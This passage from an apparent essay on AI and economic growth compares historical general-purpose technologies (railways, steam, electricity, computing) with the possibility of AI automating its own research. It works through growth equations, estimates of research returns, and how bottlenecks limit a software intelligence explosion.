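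SATzilla, which Lin Xu, Frank Hutter and colleagues described in 2008, measures features of a formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, predicts how each solver will perform, and runs the most promising one. Versions of it won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition.

SATzilla supports Hanson in that its strength came from a collection of specialised solvers written by different people. But its user runs one program and needs to know nothing about the solvers inside. The example also favours specialisation, because small differences in strategy can change a solver's running time by a factor of thousands, and few office tasks are that sensitive to strategy.

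### When a general system makes the specific tools

A general system can also use specific tools without containing them. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram notes that language models sometimes need to use his company's computing language, because some questions can be answered only by working through every step. He has a commercial interest in the example, but the point also holds for an ordinary calculator. A language model can also write a new program for a task and run it.

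Whether value lies in the general system or in the programs then depends on how we count. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a firm, each worth $10,000. We could count the programs as 100 small tools of equal value, or count the model as one tool worth $1 million. The estimate of *a* would differ enormously between the two counts, even though the firm is the same.

A more informative measure is how much value would disappear without the model. Suppose the model writes 100 programs for the firm at $500 each, and human programmers would charge $7,000 each. The firm gains $950,000 after costs with the model and $300,000 without it, so the model contributes $650,000. If a rival model could write the programs for $600 each, losing the first model would cost the firm only $10,000. General models may therefore be very valuable as a class even if any particular one is almost fully replaceable,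 which would be consistent with Hanson's view that no single project will pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson's picture suggests that progress must be gradual because people have to invent each specific tool separately. If one general system can make most of them, the need for many tools is weaker evidence that progress will be slow, and the speed depends on how long each tool takes to build and test. A program that sorts invoices can be checked against last year's invoices in minutes, but a drug for a rare disease needs trials in patients, which take years however quickly a machine designs the molecule.

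## What steam, railways, electricity and computers changed, and how fast

Steam engines drained mines, spun cotton and pulled trains, and electric motors and computers were later used in even more kinds of work. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies because they spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. They are the closest precedents for a general AI system and old enough that economists have measured their effects on whole economies.

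### Railways and the canals they replaced

In the 1950s many historians thought that railways had been decisive for American growth. The economic historian Robert Fogel doubted it. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), he calculated how much more Americans would have paid in 1890 to ship the same goods between the same places without railways. This extra cost is the railways' social saving:

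social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity shipped with the new technology

If moving a ton of wheat costs $9 by canal and $6 by rail, and railways carry ten million tons, the social saving from railways is $30 million. According to Leunig's (2010) review, *Social savings*, Fogel put the social saving for all American freight at no more than 4.7% of national product, little more than a year's growth at the time.

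The figure is low because canals were a good substitute. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Mexico and Brazil had few canals, and estimates for them around 1910 are between 20% and 40%. Fogel also pointed out that universal adoption doesn't show that a technology matters much. If railways had been slightly cheaper than canals and just as good in every other way, everyone would have used them and the economy would hardly have changed.

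His method overstates the benefit in one respect, since people would have shipped less at the higher price. A simple correction for this lowers his estimate for farm products by 28%. A more serious criticism is that he counted only savings on transport and ignored the industries that transport helped to grow. The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that some of those industries became more efficient as they expanded, and that this could make the true benefit ten times as large. David gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears, which had a 786-page catalogue by 1897 and could hardly have shipped its goods by canal.

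Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, measure a related gain from railways that Fogel's formula leaves out. In their census data, American manufacturers spent an average of 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. They take the gap as a sign that factories were producing too little, perhaps because owners had trouble borrowing or kept prices high. If a new railway line led a factory to spend $80 more and sell $100 more, the economy gained $20 on top of any saving on freight.

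They estimate that losing the railways would have reduced national productivity in 1890 by 5.5% through this effect, on top of a direct loss of 2.7% taken from Fogel. Fogel thought Americans would have dug more canals instead, but these would have offset only a small part of the loss. If lower immigration had also made the population smaller, the loss would have been 27%. That figure mostly reflects a smaller economy, since the calculation assumes that workers would have been just as well off.

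Even the largest estimate implies modest annual growth. An economy that would be 27% smaller without railways is 37% larger with them, which works out to about half a percentage point of growth a year over the sixty years from 1830 to 1890. The estimate with a fixed population works out to about 0.14 points a year.

### Steam's late contribution

The best-known estimates for steam power as a whole come from growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. A technology's contribution is the growth in its equipment per worker, multiplied by the share of national income earned by the equipment, plus the gains from making or running the equipment more cheaply. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, British steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and steam engines earned 2.2% of national income, so the added horsepower contributed 0.09 percentage points a year.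 Cheaper steam power added another 0.05.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) did this calculation for 150 years of British history and compared the results with American figures for information and communications technology.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
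| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, so the largest effect came at least eighty years later. Until 1830, steam supplied no more power in Britain than water did. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell from about 30 pounds before Watt to 12.5 with his engine, 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

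Steam's contributions add up to about 21 percentage points over the 150 years, and information technology's to about 27 points over only 28 years. Part of the difference comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts roughly estimates adds a little under 0.2 points a year to information technology's contribution. Without that adjustment the two totals are about equal, so information technology had roughly the same effect as steam in about a fifth of the time.

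The steam figures cover only stationary engines and railways, so they leave out steamships and whatever other industries invented because they had steam. Crafts also warns that growth accounting can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since people would have put their money into something else. But the omitted effects would have to be very large to make steam the main source of British growth before 1830.

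More specific improvements sometimes mattered as much. Leunig cites estimates that steam engines were worth about 0.2% of British national income in 1800, while turnpikes (toll roads) were worth at least 1.65% in 1815. He also calculates that Ford's production line produced a social saving of $453 million in 1916, or about 1% of American national income, because the real price of a Model T had fallen by $786 since 1909 and Ford sold 577,036 of the cars that year. This overstates the gain, since many of those buyers would not have bought a car at the old price. If people would have spent the same total on cars at any price, the gain was about half as large, which is still a lot for one company making one product.

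This lends some support to Hanson's view that specific tools provide much of the value, although the comparison understates steam's contribution because steam had hardly spread by 1800.

### Why factories had to change before electricity paid

Electricity spread faster than steam but still took decades. Thomas Edison opened generating stations in New York and London in the early 1880s, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* By 1929 the share was about 78% (Devine, 1983). If the share followed a logistic curve between those dates, the ratio of electric to other power doubled about every five years, and electricity passed 50% around 1920.

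David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine, and put those that needed the most power nearest the shaft. The whole system had to turn even when only a few machines were in use.

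Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order in which the work passed between them, stop one without stopping the others, and use light single-storey buildings. This required a new building, new machines and workers with different habits, so an owner with a sound steam-powered mill had good reason to wait until it wore out.

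The result showed up in the productivity figures about forty years after the first power stations. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment and raised output per worker. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major branches of manufacturing, as one would expect if the cause was a general technology and not several separate inventions.

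### A trillionfold fall in the cost of computing

Computing has improved faster than any other general tool. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that the cost of a standard calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850, when clerks did sums by hand, and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after the mid-1940s. Before then, computing productivity grew by perhaps 3% a year, about as fast as in the rest of the economy. After 1980, the cost halved about every 13 months.

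Over much of the same period, all information technology added between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points to annual American productivity growth. The two findings are consistent because, as an input gets cheaper, people put it to less valuable uses.

Social savings can't handle a price change this large. Doing by hand the calculations that a billion dollars bought in 2006 would have cost about seven billion trillion dollars, more than a hundred million times the output of the whole world. Nobody would have paid for them. If people instead spend a constant amount on computing however cheap it becomes, the benefit is

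gain = spending × ln(old price / new price)

The natural logarithm of seven trillion is about 30, so a billion dollars of spending brings a gain of about $30 billion. Under the same assumption, if computing takes 1% of national income, each halving of its cost adds about 0.7% to income. If the cost halves every 13 months, computing adds about 0.64 percentage points a year, close to the lower end of the measured contributions.

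An exponential improvement in a tool can therefore add a constant amount to growth each year. To add more, the tool has to take a larger share of spending, so people must find enough new uses for it to outweigh the fall in its price. This happened to some extent in the 1990s, when the income share of information technology equipment in American business was 6.3%, up from 3.3% in the 1970s and 1980s.

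Productivity growth can also slow while the tool keeps improving. It fell in many countries in the mid-2000s. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) counted new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s. Slower progress in computing therefore can't explain the start of the productivity slowdown.

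### Complementary inventions

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described the mechanism these technologies share in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). A general-purpose technology makes further invention more rewarding in the industries that use it, and most of its value comes from those inventions. An electric motor is of little use to a printer until somebody designs a press around it, and a baker needs a different machine designed around the motor.

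When an industry invents something that uses a general technology, it also enlarges the market for that technology, which gives the technology's makers a reason to improve it. Better versions then make new uses worthwhile. But a printer who pays for a new press doesn't share in the profit that other industries make from the better motors that follow, and motor makers don't receive all the benefit that printers get from their motors. Both sides therefore invest less, and later, than would be best for everyone together.

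Suppose a technology could eventually raise output by 20% in each of fifty equally large industries, but each industry needs its own complementary invention. If two industries complete theirs each year, the technology adds 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for 25 years. If it were useful in only one industry, it would raise total output just once, by 0.4%. The general technology has fifty times the total effect, but the full effect takes 25 years because so many industries need their own inventions.

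Growth accounting attributes the gain from a printing press redesigned for an electric motor to printing, although nobody would have built that press without the motor. Estimates of what steam or computing contributed therefore understate how much general tools matter, but overstate how much they can do without further work by other people.

### Growth over thousands of years

American economists who argue against an AI-driven acceleration usually start from this modern record. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam, electricity and computers. The essay recommends treating this as a baseline that only strong evidence should overturn.

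The baseline covers about two centuries, however, and growth was far slower before that. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson described two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, each with a roughly constant doubling time. The table uses his estimates for the first two modes. For industry, it uses the rounder figure from a later essay, because his original fit implied a doubling time of about six years, which is faster growth than the world economy has ever sustained.

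| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| Foraging | about 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 900 years |
| Industry | about 15 years |

Farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and industry by a factor of about 60. If a new mode of growth brought a similar change, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson considered this only a weak suggestion, and two transitions are very little to generalise from. They do show that a much faster mode can follow a long run of steady growth.

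Michael Kremer offered a reason for the acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). An idea can benefit everyone once one person has had it, so a larger population should produce more improvements that everybody can use. For most of history, better technology also allowed more people to survive, and their numbers grew until they were about as poor as before. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population P, and population keeps pace with technology, then

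dP/dt = c P²

where c is a constant. With P in place of P², growth would be exponential. As it is, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next take 500, 250 and 125, and population would become infinite after 2,000 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

Kremer found that, for most of history, larger populations grew faster. He also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. When Europeans reached the other regions thousands of years later, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology and the denser its population, and nobody was left alive on Flinders Island. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size. But this evidence doesn't depend on estimates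 of ancient world population, which are poor.

In the twentieth century, more ideas stopped leading to more people who could have ideas. As people became richer they had fewer children, and world population growth has fallen by more than half since its peak of about 2% a year in the 1960s. That is why the 1960 population model that Thorstad cites, which used the same kind of curve, failed so badly.

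### One smooth curve or a few separate transitions

Researchers still dispute whether growth has accelerated continuously over the long run, as Kremer's equation implies, or has shifted a few times between steady rates, as Hanson's growth modes imply. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, adding random shocks so that plagues and wars could push growth off course for centuries. The fitted model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Because real output can't become infinite, Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy could be unstable.

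In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the figures for early millennia are too uncertain to show smooth acceleration. Much of the apparent fit to that pattern comes from the large increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which a separate transition would explain just as well.

The population series that Kremer used puts the world at about 50 million people in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000. On these figures, growth averaged 0.12% a year from 1000 BC to AD 1 but only 0.04% over the next thousand years, although Kremer's equation predicts that it should have risen. In Roodman's model, a run of bad shocks can explain the slow millennium, but a model that allows large shocks is harder to refute. Other published estimates for AD 1 go as high as 400 million, which would mean that population fell over the following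 millennium.

Garfinkel's caution seems justified. The data show that growth is vastly faster today than it was among early farmers, but not whether it rose along a smooth hyperbolic path or through separate transitions. On a smooth hyperbolic path, growth should already be speeding up, yet growth in world output fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Separate transitions fit this slowdown more easily, but they give forecasters almost no basis for dating the next one.

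The Industrial Revolution was gradual for the people living through it. By the estimates Crafts uses, British output grew by 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–73. The doubling time fell from about 115 years to about 29 over roughly a century. Steam, the invention most often associated with the change, added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth as late as 1830. A small measured contribution in a technology's first decades is therefore poor evidence that it will stay unimportant, but most inventions with small contributions never become important, so it is not good evidence of a coming transition either.

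### Inventions that could not invent

Steam, electricity and computers are good precedents for how long it takes to put a general tool to work. Like the firms that adopted those tools, firms that adopt AI have buildings, machines and routines that suit an older way of working, and many will replace them only when they wear out. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti conclude from their study of past automation that the tasks people can't yet automate limit the gains from automating the rest.

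The precedents are a much weaker guide to how quickly the complementary inventions arrive, because none of these technologies did research itself. Steam engines helped to supply their own fuel by pumping water out of coal mines, but people had to work out how to build a boiler that could withstand higher pressure. Computers come closer to doing research, because engineers have long used them to design new chips. They took over calculations within the design work, while people chose what to design and judged the results.

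If an AI system could also make the complementary inventions, part of the historical delay would shrink. Suppose an industry needs ten years to invent new ways of working with a general tool, and then five years to rebuild its plants. Cutting the invention time to one year would reduce the total from fifteen years to six. Cutting it to zero would save only one more year, because the rebuilding would still take five.

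AI research could also restore the feedback Kremer described. A company that earns more from better AI can buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting for a generation to grow up. Thorstad's objection that further improvements become harder to find would still apply.

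## How research feedback could make progress accelerate

Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. Growth economists use a standard equation to work out which effect is stronger.

### Research effort and growing difficulty

Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, R is current research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast, because many of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate g:

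g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. If β is zero, past progress doesn't affect that rate.

For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If research effort grows at a constant rate, the technology therefore ends up growing r times as fast as the effort, where r, the returns to research, is

r = λ/β

In the long run, A also doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This is Wright's law with research in place of production. If people do all the research and their effort grows by 4% a year, the technology grows by 2% a year when r is 0.5 and by 8% when r is 2, but growth does not accelerate in either case.

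### When the technology does the research

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

g = δ A^(λ−β) = δ A^(β(r−1))

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises with A. Researchers call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion, because it doesn't require more computers.

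The threshold for r is 1 because each doubling of A doubles the supply of research, but maintaining the growth rate then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. The table uses β = 1 and a first doubling time of one year.

| r | Research needed after each doubling | Change in growth rate | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times as much | −13% | 3.5 years | 20 years |
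| 1 | 2 times as much | none | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times as much | +15% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that A would become infinite after about 7.7 years. The table slightly exaggerates this case, because duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. An r of 1.2 then requires a β of at most 0.83, and the growth rate rises by at most 12% with each doubling. If β is zero and λ is 1, the equation becomes the one Kremer used for population, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

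The infinite value also depends on the assumption that every improvement speeds up research immediately. Developers need time to train, test and deploy a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds this delay to the feedback loop. If today's research effort depends on the software of six months ago, A stays finite at every date, although its growth can still accelerate.

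### Harder ideas do not rule out acceleration

Thorstad's main evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured research productivity, the amount of progress per unit of research effort, in several industries. Thorstad reports that it fell eighteenfold for computer chips between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry greatly increased its spending on research.

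The same figures imply a high r. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21.5 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. Each doubling of capacity needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before, so if chips could have done chip designers' work, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the need for it.

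Falling research productivity therefore shows that β is above zero, but r could still be above or below 1. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about a third, so each doubling of productivity takes about eight times as much research effort as the last. The forecast for AI depends on the value of r for AI software.

### Estimates of r for AI software

In principle, r is easy to estimate by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort, but it is hard to decide whose effort to count. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use computer chess as an example. One could count only the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. If a program's efficiency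 doubles every year, r is 1 if one counts a narrow group that also doubles every year, but 1.7 if one counts a broader group that grows by 50% a year.

Better statistics often can't settle the choice. Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming effort had no effect. Single advances also distort short records. For example, the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

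Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the threshold to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), asking whether r would be above 1 if AI had already automated all AI research. Whitfill and Wu note in *Estimating the Substitutability Between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* (2025) that Forethought, Eth and Davidson's organisation, and the research group Epoch AI both think r could be above 1, although the evidence is mixed.

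Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published Epoch AI's later estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields, and the whole 90% range was above 1 for language models, but all the estimates were very uncertain.

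Ho and Whitfill then measured research input by OpenAI's staff and computing power ("compute") from 2022 to 2025, instead of by papers. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute made up roughly two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two thirds of the weight, which makes research input grow about 3.2-fold a year. They put the growth in software efficiency at about threefold a year. Since r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input, it equals ln 3 divided by ln 3.2, or about 0.94.

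This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. If research outside the AI companies grew more slowly than research inside them, counting both would raise r. The growth rate of software efficiency matters even more, and Tadepalli notes that published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. With the same inputs, r would be 0.6 if efficiency doubled each year and 2 if it grew tenfold each year.

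A better growth rate would not be enough if the gains came from something other than new algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better training data, and that much of the rest may come from a few algorithms whose benefits grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with the transformer support the second possibility. If past gains depended on rapidly growing compute, AI researchers working on a fixed set of computers should find it harder to repeat them.

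A fixed supply of compute may also limit the experiments that researchers can run. Ho and Whitfill point out that even a very large number of AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. In their simplest correction, adding researchers alone increases research input only a third as much as adding both researchers and compute. This cuts each of their estimates of r to a third of its original value, which is below 1 in every case.

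Tadepalli estimates the returns from software efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. He treats compute as a way to run AI researchers and leaves out its use for experiments, so this estimate doesn't include Ho and Whitfill's correction. In his simulations, an explosion also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, and it occurs 49% of the time. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

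The central estimates are close to 1, but this is not good evidence that the true value is close to 1. The combined ranges include both rapid acceleration and a clear slowdown, and changing the data or the role given to compute can move an estimate across the threshold.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). His version relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After about 24 steps, the latest machine would be ten times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

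If the thesis is false, the sequence may end early. Suppose the first step brings a gain of 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. However many steps follow, the machines will never be more than about 21% more intelligent than their human designers.

Proportional steps don't guarantee acceleration either. If each step adds 10% and takes a year, growth is exponential, which corresponds to an r of 1. Growth accelerates only if later steps add a larger percentage or take less time.

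Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. A fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person made an enormous difference to what Turing designed, since he helped to invent the computer. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out Thorstad's two replies. Turing is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so his example can't show that returns stay high as a field matures. He may also have been better at design than equally intelligent colleagues, in which case his success isn't evidence about intelligence. Both are good replies to the example, but they leave open whether the thesis is true.

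Thorstad's more general objection is that even a slow rise in the difficulty of finding ideas adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. A commenter on the post pointed out that progress can still accelerate if research output rises faster than the difficulty, that is, if r is above 1. Thorstad's examples of falling research productivity are therefore not enough. He needs evidence that r is below 1, or will fall below 1 before machines get far ahead of people.

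The objection works better against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of the book's calculations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom assumes that the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence falls in inverse proportion to the intelligence already reached. Every doubling then takes the same total effort, so β is zero, which is inconsistent with the record of chips and most other technologies.

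Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The same reader answered that the argument for acceleration doesn't depend on a measure of intelligence. If the price of a year's worth of research falls fast enough, the amount of research can grow hyperbolically, even if performance on tasks like chess improves slowly.

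This reply supports an explosion in the quantity of research, but not necessarily in its quality. Ho and Whitfill note that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The growth equation doesn't capture this difference, because doubling the number of researchers increases R by the same amount as doubling their productivity.

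Finally, Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. The reader cited Roodman's work on hyperbolic growth as a reason to find the claim less extraordinary, but the historical data can't distinguish smooth acceleration from a few separate transitions. Thorstad is right that the evidence doesn't establish an explosion, but it also doesn't justify his view that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, unless the hypothesis includes his requirement that the acceleration continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

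### An explosion is a steep S-curve

No software can become infinitely efficient, so even a model with r above 1 should include a ceiling. Growth in such a model speeds up at first, then slows and eventually stops as the software approaches its limit. People who expect an explosion and people who expect an S-curve can therefore agree on the general shape of the curve but disagree about how high and steep it is.

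Suppose again that r is 1.2, β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If we ignore the slowdown just below the ceiling, software would improve a millionfold in 7.2 years, and growth would by then be 16 times as fast as at the start. A second millionfold improvement would take another five months. If r were 1, it would take another twenty years. When r is above 1, a higher ceiling therefore allows far more improvement but barely delays the end of the explosion.

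In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that roughly six to sixteen orders of magnitude of improvement would remain once AI can do all AI research. If r stayed at 1.2, growth would speed up about 16-fold over six orders of magnitude and about 1,600-fold over sixteen. They concluded that an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but was unlikely to compress more than ten.

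The estimate of the ceiling relies mainly on judgement. The researchers asked people how far software could surpass the human brain's efficiency, and had others review the answers. In a comment on the paper, its author calls these estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that a much wider range would be fair. Using that wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

A shortage of computing power may also limit the speed of progress long before software reaches its maximum efficiency. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as it is today.

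### How strong the feedback was in 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe AI development as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of the strengths of its links, such as how much an improvement in AI raises research output and how much additional research improves AI. In a rough calculation from existing data, they find that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

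Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 1% improvement, which then produces another 0.1%, and so on. The total is about 11%, so the loop adds little. If each round returned half of the previous gain, the total would be 20%, and if each returned nine tenths, it would be 100%. A loop can therefore strengthen a great deal with little visible effect, then make a large difference as it approaches the threshold where each round returns the whole of the previous gain.

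Cunningham and colleagues also allow that AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. A strong feedback loop would then make AI better at AI research but do little to increase the share of other work it can do.

In a September 2026 system card (a document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI in its own assessment. This is compatible with large gains for individual researchers. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, AI would have to multiply researchers' output eightfold to double total research input on the same computers. A threefold gain would raise it by only 44%.

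OpenAI and other developers report that AI has made their research faster, but Tadepalli notes that each uses different statistics and that it is unclear which ones matter for forecasting an explosion. Self-reported speedups can also be wrong. In METR's 2025 study of experienced programmers, the participants thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so this result should not be read as an estimate of their current effect.

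Estimating r requires a series of measurements that shows how much each further improvement in AI adds to the speed of research. A single measurement of the speed-up is not enough, even if it is accurate, because the speed-up might not grow. If AI made research 50% faster once and later models added nothing, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating.

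## What feedback does when AI can do only part of the research

The condition that r exceeds 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that a project takes a team of people 100 days, and that AI can do 90 days of that work instantly. The project still takes 10 days, so the team can finish ten times as many projects. Faster or cheaper AI won't raise that number, because AI's part already takes no time.

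Extra AI work can often partly make up for scarce human work, though the tenfold limit assumes it can't. If people have time to choose only ten experiments a week, AI can run more versions of each and analyse the results more carefully. The substitution elasticity, σ, measures how easily work on one task can substitute for work on another. At zero, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Between zero and 1, abundant work on some tasks helps but can't replace the others. Above 1, enough work on one task can replace the rest entirely.

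For σ below 1, Tadepalli derives the most research that people and an unlimited supply of AI labour can produce together:

L (1 − c)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is human research labour, measured by what people would produce without AI. c is coverage, here the share of research work that AI can do. The table gives the limit as a multiple of L.

| Coverage c | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
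| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 130,000 |

The formula combines two effects. When AI takes over 90% of the work, people can concentrate on the other 10%, so each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. Abundant AI work on the automated tasks also partly makes up for the scarcity of human labour on the rest. If σ is 0.61, this second effect multiplies output by about 37, so the two effects together multiply it by about 370.

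Research output approaches this limit slowly. With c at 90% and σ at 0.61, AI labour equal to 100 times the human workforce raises output 68-fold, and AI labour equal to 10,000 times the workforce raises it about 315-fold.

As AI makes some research tasks more productive, the tasks it can't do take up a growing share of the time and money. Economists call this kind of drag a Baumol effect. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, so it becomes relatively more expensive as other work becomes more productive.

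In protein research, for example, scientists had worked out about 170,000 structures by experiment in fifty years, and AI has since predicted more than 200 million (Iyer, *Does AI speed up research?*). Researchers can now choose better candidates for testing, but they still have to make the proteins in a laboratory. Charles Jones (2026) gives a simpler example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*: computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

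### Why coverage and efficiency must both improve

Tadepalli adds the bottleneck to the growth equation for research. He divides AI progress into capability, meaning how many AI research tasks AI can perform, and efficiency, meaning its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. If a model writes better code with the same computing power, he counts that as efficiency, because he treats doing a task better and doing it with less computing power as interchangeable.

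He holds the number of people and computers fixed and asks whether software progress alone could keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the bottleneck eventually stops the acceleration. With coverage held at 90% and σ at 0.61, research output cannot exceed 370 times what people produce alone. Each improvement also takes more research than the last, so growth slows as output nears that limit.

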